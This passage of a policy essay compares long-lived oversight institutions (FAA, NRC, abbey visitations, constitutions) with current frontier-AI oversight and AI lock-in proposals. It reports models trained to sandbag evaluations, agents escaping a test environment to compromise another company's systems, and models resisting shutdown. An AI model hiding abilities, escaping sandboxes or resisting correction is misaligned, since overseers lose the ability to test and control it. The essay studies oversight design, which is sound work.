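The House report blames regulatory capture, but a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was sound and that the agency should keep delegating. The department's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

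This suggests that ignorance explains part of the failure. A duty to disclose would have helped if the FAA's engineers would have objected to MCAS had they understood it. But if their managers would have overruled them anyway, the FAA needed more independence.

It probably needed both. The inspector general also concluded that Boeing's arrangement did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The tests took place after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again and Boeing and the FAA were both under intense scrutiny.

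### Changes to delegation since the crashes

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. This time the agency itself judged whether the design changes met its rules, HSToday reported. The next month, Congress passed a reform law that requires the FAA to approve individual representatives and appoint safety advisers to work with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The law also makes it illegal to unduly pressure the representatives, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains.

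These reforms concerned design more than production. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. That October, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes ineffective.

The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that a finished plane is safe to fly. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some again, with the two alternating weeks. According to FAA (2026), after eight months in which Boeing and the agency had comparable findings about production quality, the agency returned the job to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

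Alternating weeks between Boeing and the FAA was a sensible test, because both sets of inspectors checked planes from the same factories. But Boeing knew about the comparison and had a strong reason to do well. The test also covered only the last stage of production, so it could not show whether a Boeing employee would tell the FAA about a design flaw when doing so risked an expensive delay. Several employees had failed to do that with MCAS. If the FAA kept inspecting planes for a few randomly chosen weeks each year, it could at least see whether the results stay similar.

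### Political control of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Politicians can also weaken an overseer, even when the industry has no influence over its staff. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for regulation. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

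On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The agency had nine months to propose new rules and 18 to finish them. Trump also ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reorganize its staff and reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer. An earlier order had required independent agencies to send major rules to the White House for review.

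Three weeks later the White House fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. Hanson said the president had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The other commissioners could see that they might be fired too if they disagreed with the president. Legal protection from removal helps only if presidents respect it or courts enforce it.

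Some of the changes that followed look reasonable. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished their safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months, instead of the planned 27. In 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, a set of rules that gives designers of advanced reactors more freedom in how they meet safety requirements. Congress had asked for such rules in 2019, well before the president's order.

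Changes at the Department of Energy are more worrying. Under another order from May 2025, the department can approve some experimental reactors without an NRC license. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety and security rules for these reactors and shared them with the companies but not the public. The department had cut more than 750 pages from the rules and raised the dose of radiation a worker could receive before an accident investigation was required. Shorter rules can be just as safe, but outsiders need to see these rules to judge whether they are.

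### The cost of too much caution

The government argues that the NRC guarded against remote risks while ignoring the harm of not building reactors. According to the president's order, the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Without nuclear power, countries often burn more coal and gas. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its reactors led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution.

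Suppose one more year of reviewing a reactor keeps a fossil-fuel plant running, whose pollution kills 20 people, and the accident the reviewers fear would kill 10,000. Counting only deaths, the extra year is worthwhile if it reduces the reactor's lifetime chance of such an accident by more than 20/10,000, or 1 in 500. If that chance is already below 1 in 500, the extra year cannot save enough lives to justify the delay.

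This is a strong argument against endless review, but it relies on a risk estimate that the review is supposed to check. Boeing had underestimated how dangerous an MCAS failure would be, and a more thorough review might have corrected that. Slow licensing is also only part of the reason the US has built so few reactors. The two newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licenses in 2012 and took more than 11 years to build.

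Even if the NRC was too cautious, that justifies changing its rules openly, not firing people who might object. Supporters of presidential control reply that an independent agency can be stubbornly wrong for decades, and that voters need some way to correct it. But Congress could correct the NRC without ending its independence. In 2024 large majorities of both parties passed a law telling the agency to work more efficiently, and they left the commissioners' protection from removal in place.

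### Visits to Benedictine abbeys

Benedictine monks have a much older way of checking on people in charge. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. Every four or five years, monks from outside an abbey formally inspect it on behalf of a regional association of abbeys. During this inspection, called a visitation, they examine the accounts and interview the monks about discipline, relations with their superiors and abuses of authority.

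The abbeys lasted 463 years on average. This figure ignores the years before 1000 and temporary closures, and it counts a refounded abbey as a new one, which brings the total to 150. Outside forces, such as the Reformation and the state's seizure of church property, closed 53% of the abbeys. Another 17% still exist, and 4% closed voluntarily. The remaining 26% failed from within, half of them through mismanagement and the rest through failures of control, such as hostile takeovers, or by becoming collegiate churches, whose members could own property.

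Outside forces closed so many abbeys before they could fail from within that a yearly rate is more informative than the 26%. The 150 abbeys lasted a combined 69,000 years or so and had about 40 internal failures, or 0.06% a year. At that rate, an abbey would have an 84% chance of going 300 years without an internal failure.

That record is impressive, but it's hard to know how much of it is due to visitation, because Rost and colleagues didn't compare these abbeys with similar ones that had no visits. The monks also elected their abbot, chose new members carefully and usually stayed for life. And an abbey could be badly run for decades without closing.

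Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues (2015) later tested visitation more directly in *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures*. They surveyed 106 men's communities from several Catholic orders in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and compared the answers with evidence from the child abuse scandals of 2010, which seriously affected 14 of the communities. Communities whose visitors paid more attention to rules and spiritual life than to finances had fewer cases of abuse and other serious misconduct. More frequent visits were also associated with fewer abuse cases, but that link disappeared when the researchers included other misconduct.

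Fourteen cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and some leaders may have described their visitations after the scandals broke. But the scandals exposed the limits of visitation. Benedictine and Jesuit institutions were among the worst affected, even though the Jesuits had visits almost every year. Communities knew when the visitors were coming, and the visitors belonged to the same order, so they had its reputation to protect. Franciscan rules even forbade visitors to name friars about whom they had learned something harmful. Visitors normally spoke to every member of the community, but not to the children in the community's care.

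### Investigators, rivals and people at risk

One way to avoid such shared loyalties is to have a separate body investigate accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board examines plane crashes but doesn't certify planes, so it has no earlier approval to defend. After a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, the board blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to spot the flaw. Barkett and colleagues recommend the board as a model, partly because it publishes its full findings. However, it can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, and it mostly learns from failures that have already happened. It is also vulnerable to politics, as when the White House removed its vice chairman in May 2025.

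Another option is to have several overseers, but a second overseer helps only if it does some of the checking itself. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did. But they had previously accepted the plane largely because the FAA had certified it, so they had provided little independent protection against the flaws in MCAS.

Competition can also weaken oversight if companies can choose their overseer. Developers of some experimental reactors can now go to the Department of Energy instead of the NRC, which gives both agencies a reason to be less demanding. It is safer for the law to decide who inspects whom. At many American banks, federal and state examiners take turns on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Because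 both groups examined the same banks, the difference showed that state examiners were more lenient, which neither group could have discovered from its own results alone.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a different solution among people who share pastures, forests and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared arrangements that had lasted, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. In the lasting ones, the monitors were either users or answerable to the users. On some Spanish canals, farmers took water in turn, and the next farmer in line was waiting and would notice if a neighbor took too long. Monitoring therefore took almost no extra effort, and the person doing it had a good reason to stay alert.

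Ostrom and two colleagues later studied 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries and found that forests were in better condition where users regularly monitored one another. This doesn't prove that monitoring improved the forests, since people may be more willing to monitor when a forest is still worth protecting.

The principle is harder to apply to radiation or flight software, because the people at risk can't see the danger. They can still choose and dismiss the experts who look for it. They also need some power over the people running the site. At the Giant Mine, local governments and Indigenous groups help appoint the oversight board, but it has struggled to get its recommendations carried out. People at risk also don't always want strict oversight, especially if the site employs many of them.

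A good arrangement could therefore have local people appoint some of the inspectors and a national body appoint the others. Inspectors would be assigned to sites by law, with no say from the sites' managers, and would publish their findings. If the two groups kept reaching different conclusions about the same sites, a separate investigator could find out why.

### Broken promises and outdated rules

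Independent overseers still need rules, and a legislature can undo any promise its predecessors made. Congress agreed in 1982 on a search for nuclear waste sites, but in 1987 it used a budget bill to drop that search and single out Yucca Mountain, according to the National Research Council. The other two finalists for the first repository were in Texas and Washington, the home states of the Speaker and majority leader of the House.

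A practical reason for the change was that studying three sites had become very expensive. But the states that benefited had much more power in Congress than Nevada, which did not consent. Breaking the promise may have saved money on studies, but Nevada fought the project for decades and it produced no repository.

A rule that nobody updates can be just as dangerous. In 1912 the *Titanic* carried more lifeboats than British law required, but they had room for only about half the people on board. The regulations dated from 1894, and their top category was for ships of 10,000 tons or more, while the *Titanic* was over 46,000 tons. The MAX also followed older rules, for modified versions of existing planes. In 2021 the inspector general recommended updating those rules to take better account of new technology, and still lists that recommendation as open.

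### How long constitutions last

Constitutions are the most serious attempt to make rules last, but most don't last long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, studied constitutions from around the world since 1789 and estimated that a new one had about an even chance of surviving 19 years. That corresponds to about a 3.6% chance of ending each year, close to the 3.8% for US government agencies created after 1946. Writing a safety duty into a constitution therefore can't guarantee that the duty will last 300 years.

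Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tended to last longer when they were easy to amend, inclusive, and detailed. Easy amendment lets a country fix a problem without replacing the whole document. If many groups help write a constitution, more of them have a reason to defend it. Detail is the more surprising feature. Negotiating the details takes effort that the parties don't want to waste, and it's easier to see when someone has broken a specific promise. India's constitution is one of the longest in the world, and parliament has amended it more than 100 times since 1950.

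The United States is an obvious exception. Its constitution is short and very hard to amend, but courts have kept it usable by reinterpreting it. The finding about amendment is also uncertain, because politics as well as the text affects how hard a constitution is to change. In 2015 Ginsburg and Melton themselves found that a country's habit of amending mattered more than its formal amendment rules. A constitution can also last a long time and still be bad.

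Still, these findings suggest that a safety institution should be specific about what it promises and flexible about how it keeps the promise. The Dutch flood law does roughly this by limiting the yearly chance of flooding while letting engineers change how they build the dikes.

### What to make hard to change

One way to protect a promise is to require two votes with an election in between, as Sweden does for changes to its constitution. Suppose a parliament sits for four years, and after a friendly parliament there is a one in five chance that the next one will want to abolish the safety body. If one vote is enough, the body will last about five parliaments, or 20 years, on average. If two parliaments in a row must agree, the average number of parliaments is

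(1 + 1/*p*) / *r*

where *p* is the chance that a hostile parliament follows a friendly one, and *r* is the chance that a hostile parliament follows another hostile one. If *r* is also one in five, the body lasts 30 parliaments, or 120 years. But voters often reelect the same parties. If *r* is 60%, it lasts only 40 years. Requiring the consent of people near the hazard as well would add a check that doesn't depend on the same election.

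Such protection should cover only the parts of the institution that need it. The table gives one way to divide them.

| What the rule covers | How to change it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| The duty to guard the hazard, and people's right to see the results | Two votes with an election in between | The legislature, with the consent of people at risk |
| How overseers get and lose their jobs | Two votes with an election in between | The legislature, but never the organization they oversee |
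| The safety goal, such as the highest acceptable yearly risk | An ordinary law, after a published outside review | The legislature |
| Methods, such as instruments and inspection schedules | A written decision with reasons and a review date | The overseer, with a right of appeal for the site and its neighbors |

The hardest choice is how difficult the safety goal should be to change. A government can weaken an easily changed goal whenever it becomes inconvenient, but if the goal is too hard to change, people may have to live with a mistaken estimate of the risk for generations. Setting the goal in an ordinary law is a reasonable compromise because it lets voters respond to new evidence, while the published review makes it harder to hide a weaker standard in a budget bill.

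Overseers may also find it easier to add rules than to remove them, because people blame overseers for accidents but rarely for delays. Each rule should therefore expire on its review date unless the overseer can explain why it is still needed. The duty to guard the hazard should continue even if someone misses a review.

If local people have a veto, they might keep a site open for the jobs it provides, long after it has stopped being dangerous. The founders should therefore write down the condition that would end the duty, such as a level of radioactivity at which the waste no longer needs guarding, and have outside experts decide when the site has met it.

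## How present AI oversight measures up

Before 2023, no government had a specialist body to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time. The bodies that now exist are too young for anyone to know whether they will stay vigilant for decades. But outsiders can already check who funds them, what laws support them, and whether AI companies follow their own safety policies.

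### Who oversees frontier AI

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests leading models before and after their release. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it and put more emphasis on national security and crime, according to ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). It depends on companies agreeing to give it access. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He did not order them to accept the evaluations.

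The American counterpart has much less money. Reich (2025) recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that Congress had never authorized or funded what was then the US AI Safety Institute, so the Commerce Department paid for a small staff with whatever money it could spare. Reich worked there on loan from Stanford University, at no cost to the government. SSTI reported that in 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main contact in government for testing AI. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

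The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

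In the United States, most binding rules come from states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

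The companies write the frameworks themselves. A typical one lists the dangerous abilities a company will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. In September 2026 Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

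### Five tests of staying power

The table rates these arrangements on the conditions that matter most for lasting vigilance. The ratings are judgments, and a good rating means only that an arrangement has a feature likely to help.

| Overseer | Secure money | Retained knowledge | Tested alertness | Independence | Rules that are revisable but hard to drop quietly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Fair: growing, but ministers can cut it | Good: a large technical staff | Fair: it has published failures of its own methods | Fair: it sits in a ministry and needs companies' consent | Weak: it has no law of its own |
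| US center | Weak: up to $10 million a year | Weak: departures and no permanent leader | Unknown: it stopped publishing its evaluations | Weak: it serves as industry's contact and may answer to the White House | Weak: a bill to put it into law is pending |
| EU AI Office | Fair: it shares the Commission's budget | Fair: more than 125 staff, with many other duties | Unknown: its enforcement powers are new | Fair: it has legal powers but belongs to a political body | Good: changing the duties takes a new law |
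| State laws | Fair: enforcement depends on state budgets | Weak: few technical staff | Weak: no required audits until 2028 | Good toward companies, weaker toward Congress | Good, unless Congress overrides them |
| Company frameworks | Good while business is good | Good: companies know their own models best | Mixed: companies mostly test themselves | Weak: the company judges its own products | Weak: the company can rewrite them |

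The two national institutes differ most clearly in funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave the US center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission costs roughly $1 billion a year. In June a House committee unanimously backed a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

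Britain is moving faster. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the UK institute an additional £120 million. The same package creates a government laboratory for biological threats, which will receive up to £200 million in free use of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be a good deal for taxpayers, but the institute should avoid the same arrangement, because a safety body that relies on gifts from the companies it studies has a reason not to upset them.

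An institution's knowledge depends on people staying. The US center has had at least four heads since February 2024, including one whom the government hired and fired within days in April 2026. The director of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now runs it as well. Its staff can still do useful technical work. In November they published draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, which NIST opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But this guidance doesn't show whether the center would notice a dangerous model, and the center had stopped publishing its evaluations by August.

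The UK institute has planted faults to check its own methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained some of five models to hide their abilities during tests, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Airports use seeded tests of this kind, and publishing a bad result is a good sign. The second team knew what to look for, though, so the institute would learn more if outsiders planted faults in its routine evaluations without warning.

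The independence of AI oversight is uncertain in the US. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this link could bring the center more influence and money. But in 2025 the president dismissed a nuclear commissioner whose position was backed by law, which shows how little protection an office has without such backing.

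The last test is whether oversight rests on law. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that oversight set up by law will outlast oversight that depends on a president's support. President Biden's main executive order on AI was revoked less than a week into the next administration. The article supports a bill that would let AI whistleblowers go to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided their case within 180 days, so a hostile administration could delay a case but couldn't keep it from being heard.

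One of the article's examples shows that law alone is not enough. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995. State AI laws face a different risk, because Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, have drafted a federal framework that would override many of them while adding some national safety rules. If the national rules were weaker or unfunded, the country could lose its strictest oversight in a single vote.

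### Whether AI companies are drifting

Even good outside oversight depends on what happens inside the companies. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers show four mechanisms that preceded the Challenger accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the 737 MAX crashes:

- *Production pressure.* Companies race one another, and the US races China, so people who want to delay a model have to prove that it is dangerous.
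- *False assurance from success.* Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests of the next.
- *Structural secrecy.* Safety researchers and the executives who decide on releases work in different parts of the company, so warnings may not reach the people who could act on them.
- *Erosion of independent oversight.* Companies write, carry out and enforce most of the policies that are supposed to restrain them.

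Their recommendations follow from these mechanisms. A safety team should be able to stop a release without permission from the managers responsible for shipping it. Before each release, staff should imagine that it has gone badly wrong and work out why. Managers should answer safety objections in writing. A company should need positive evidence of safety to move a model from limited to wider use. Outside evaluators should get their funding from someone other than the companies they evaluate.

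These precautions are sensible, and most would be worth taking even if the theory behind them were wrong. The theory has less support because it rests on three disasters that Barkett and colleagues chose for their unusually full records. Almost every company in a competitive industry is under pressure to ship products, so that pressure is weak evidence that an AI company will fail.

The fourth mechanism also fits AI less well than it fits Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration had authority built up over decades that it could give away, while AI companies had almost no specialist oversight until 2023 and have had more each year since. AI oversight started very weak and may be growing too slowly.

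Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies are much more aware of safety risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. This might make drift less likely. But awareness alone isn't enough, since NASA lost Columbia seven years after Vaughan's book on Challenger came out.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and compromised the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on the incident as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. A single failure can't show whether OpenAI's standards had been slipping or had never been high enough, but publishing the report makes it easier for other companies to learn from the incident.

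### What companies changed in their frameworks

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell drift from learning. Companies that are learning would revise their safety policies when they get new information about risk, while companies that are drifting would loosen them in response to competition. Several revisions from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough first test.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the safeguards in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that safeguards at one company do little for society if others don't have them. In April, OpenAI added a clause to its own framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more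 protective than the rival's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and said it would address that risk through other policies.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind drew on its own research to add harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for. It also paid more attention to models that might resist being corrected or shut down.

The largest change came in February 2026, when a new version of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitment, made in 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic instead set out safety goals and promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. It justified the change by saying that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that some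 of the strictest safeguards were probably beyond any single company. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

These revisions show both learning and drift by the test Barkett and colleagues propose. The one clear tightening followed new research, while companies mostly cited competitors when loosening. Anthropic cited both competitors and the difficulty of interpreting tests, which was real information about risk. Four revisions from three companies are far too few to settle the question. A proper study would collect every revision by every large developer, have people who don't know the dates rate each one as stricter or looser, and compare the timing with rivals' releases and safety incidents.

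The competitor clauses are worrying whatever the motive behind them. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes research that identified concerns with letting companies lower their safeguards in response to rivals' releases. Suppose three companies each promise to stay slightly safer than the least careful of the others. If one cuts its safeguards, the other two can cut theirs almost as far without breaking their promises.

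Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is still serious. The company is in a similar position to the people of the Dutch seafront polders, who paid for a dike that also protected their neighbors. They needed a law that made everyone pay, and a promise to pause probably needs a law that binds every company. At present, a company can drop its most important promise as easily as it can change a testing method.

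California's law makes it harder for a large developer to weaken its safety framework quietly. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer can still weaken the framework, but outsiders get a dated record of each material change, which they would need to study drift.

### Why AI is harder to watch than a dike

Dikes change slowly enough for Dutch engineers to check them every twelve years, but AI changes within months. The UK institute wrote in a letter that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). AI therefore has no safeguard like the bedrock around a nuclear repository,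 which would keep protecting people if the guards left.

A yearly inspection can miss much of what happens between visits. A model that is replaced after six months has only an even chance of being in use during the inspection, and one that is replaced after three months has a one in four chance. Illinois's auditors can partly make up for this by examining records of earlier models, but they would find a problem only after the public had been exposed to it. The audits will also be much less useful if companies can choose and pay lenient auditors, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there.

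At a waste site, the danger is that people will forget what they once knew. An AI overseer also has to keep learning things that only the companies know. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to judge frontier systems mainly by building them, so the gap in expertise between companies and outsiders widens every year. GovAI calls expertise and staffing in government bodies "uncomfortably scarce". The UK institute has dealt with this partly by hiring senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These hires bring knowledge it could hardly get otherwise, but they also tie it more closely to the companies it tests.

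The companies have their own reasons to cooperate. Reich points out that outside testing lets them say someone else has checked their work, and may help protect them from liability. No company had left the US testing arrangement by January 2025, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But companies have the least incentive to cooperate when a test might delay a valuable product, which is when the public most needs the test.

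Unlike buried waste, AI has frequent small failures, as aviation does, because huge numbers of people use it every day. An overseer could learn a great deal from these failures if someone collected the reports. The state laws require companies to report only critical incidents, which leaves out most near misses. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault system like the one NASA runs for pilots. It would cost little compared with most other kinds of oversight, but the small failures it recorded might give no warning of a new kind of large one.

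### What a long halt would have to maintain

Some people want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition banning large training runs and dangerous AI research until development could continue safely. The ban has no fixed end date, so the coalition might have to monitor compliance for decades.

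The plan would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, far fewer than today's leading models need. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and might average 40% of that in training. The time that 16 of them would need to reach the limit is therefore

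10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. A group that stayed just below the monitoring threshold would probably give up or get caught before then.

This margin would shrink as technology improved. The table assumes chips deliver 30% more computing per dollar each year, close to what the research group Epoch AI has estimated for recent years. It also assumes algorithms become 10% more efficient each year, so developers need fewer calculations for the same result.

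| Years into the halt | Cost of computing power equal to 16 H100s | Time for it to match a run at today's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | 5 years |
| 10 | $36,000 | 23 months |
| 20 | $2,600 | 9 months |
| 30 | $190 | 3 months |

After 20 years, millions of people could afford enough computing power to match a banned run in less than a year. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits, and each time inspectors would have to watch far more people. Algorithms matter even more than chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year. If that continued in secret for only five years, 16 chips could then match today's limit in about a week. This is why the plan restricts research as well as computing.

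A halt might slow these trends. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could limit production, and algorithms would probably improve much more slowly if research were illegal. But the coalition would have to guard the factories and the chip registry, and enforce the research ban, for as long as the halt lasted. Its members would also have to keep agreeing that the danger was real, even though a successful halt would mean decades without a disaster.

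Inspectors would also have to understand frontier AI to recognize a banned experiment, but 30 years into the halt, hardly anyone would have worked on it legally. If MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about nuclear weapons also applies to AI, cheats would lose skill too, which would help maintain the halt. However, AI researchers write much of their knowledge down as code, and anyone who kept a copy could run it. A small, closely guarded research team could preserve the skills inspectors need, but the banned work might continue there.

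Scher and colleagues acknowledge that improvements in AI could make their agreement less effective and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. Unlike a cesium store, which gets safer with time, a limit on computing gets weaker every year, so their plan is more convincing as a way to gain time than as a permanent barrier.

### The case against planning so far ahead

Planning for centuries may seem pointless if the next decade decides how AI turns out. An institution designed to last 300 years will not have helped if companies soon build systems that nobody can control, and it may not be needed if researchers find a reliable way to make AI safe. On this view, the UK institute should spend its money on testing the next model and consider its own survival later.

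This is a good reason not to build an elaborate institution for the year 2300, but durability matters even over ten years. Postwar US agencies disappeared at a rate of 3.8% a year. At that rate, a new body has about a one in three chance of disappearing within a decade. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk peaks about five years after an agency starts work. The US center got its first director in February 2024, so its risk would peak around the time the next president takes office in January 2029.

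Early choices about money can also be hard to undo. Congress kept control of spending from the Nuclear Waste Fund, and the money is still stuck there four decades later. AI oversight could become similarly hard to change if it came to depend on companies' consent or free access to their models. Companies would then have a reason to defend the arrangement, and their growing wealth would make them harder to overrule each year.

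Mistakes can also become permanent, so legislators should write as little as possible into law. The EU's AI Act is a reasonable model. It puts developers' basic duties in law but lets the Commission change the amount of computing power at which a model counts as especially risky. A threshold fixed in the law might be out of date before parliament could amend it.

The bill for the US center could be an early test of whether Congress will make such choices in time. It would give the center a legal basis and authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. In early December, US science agencies were running on a stopgap budget due to expire on the 11th, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

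## Whether AI could keep an institution vigilant

An AI system could read a waste site's sensors for decades without getting bored or retiring. If it also understood why the site needed guarding, it might avoid several of the ways human institutions lose vigilance. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, presents the most ambitious version of this idea. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. The report claims only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

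### How the lock-in argument works

The argument that AI could keep an institution vigilant starts with preserving what its founders meant. A written rule leaves out most of what the founders thought, so later readers have to guess how it applies to situations the founders never imagined. An AGI could discuss the rule with the founders at length, including the hard cases, and the institution could then store the AGI as a digital file. Computers can repair small errors in such a file, and with copies on several continents, it would survive any local disaster.

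The institution would also have to interpret its goals in new situations. Suppose the founders wanted nobody to disturb a waste repository, and 400 years later a company wants to draw heat from the rock with a technique the founders had never heard of. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the technique and ask whether it fits the founders' purpose. How someone presents the facts can affect the answer, so the institution would brief several copies differently and have them compare conclusions.

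The AI systems that do the daily work have to keep learning, which might gradually change their goals. To prevent this, the institution could often reset them to a state it had already tested. Copies with less exposure to the daily work could approve important decisions, and testers could put the working systems through simulated emergencies.

Finally, the institution has to survive its opponents. If AI did all its essential work, including energy production and defense, no strike or mutiny by human staff could stop it. With uncontested military and economic power, the institution could also watch anyone who might threaten it.

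The philosopher William MacAskill applies the argument to constitutions and treaties in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He compares reloading the original AI to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could have AI enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it. This would be an awkward way to enforce a long halt to AI development, because the countries would first have to build something close to what they wanted to ban.

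### What the argument assumes

Even people who take lock-in seriously have found it hard to defend. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point of his case that this could be the most important century in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues argue for it in much more detail, but their argument still depends on two large assumptions.

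More importantly, the AI must reliably hold the goals its builders intended. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. They think a dominant institution would find it easier than AI companies do, because it could use AI no smarter than people, spend years examining each system and ban less careful competitors. But they are less confident about getting the AI's goals right than about storing goals or defending the institution. If the builders gave the AI the wrong goals, the institution would preserve those just as carefully.

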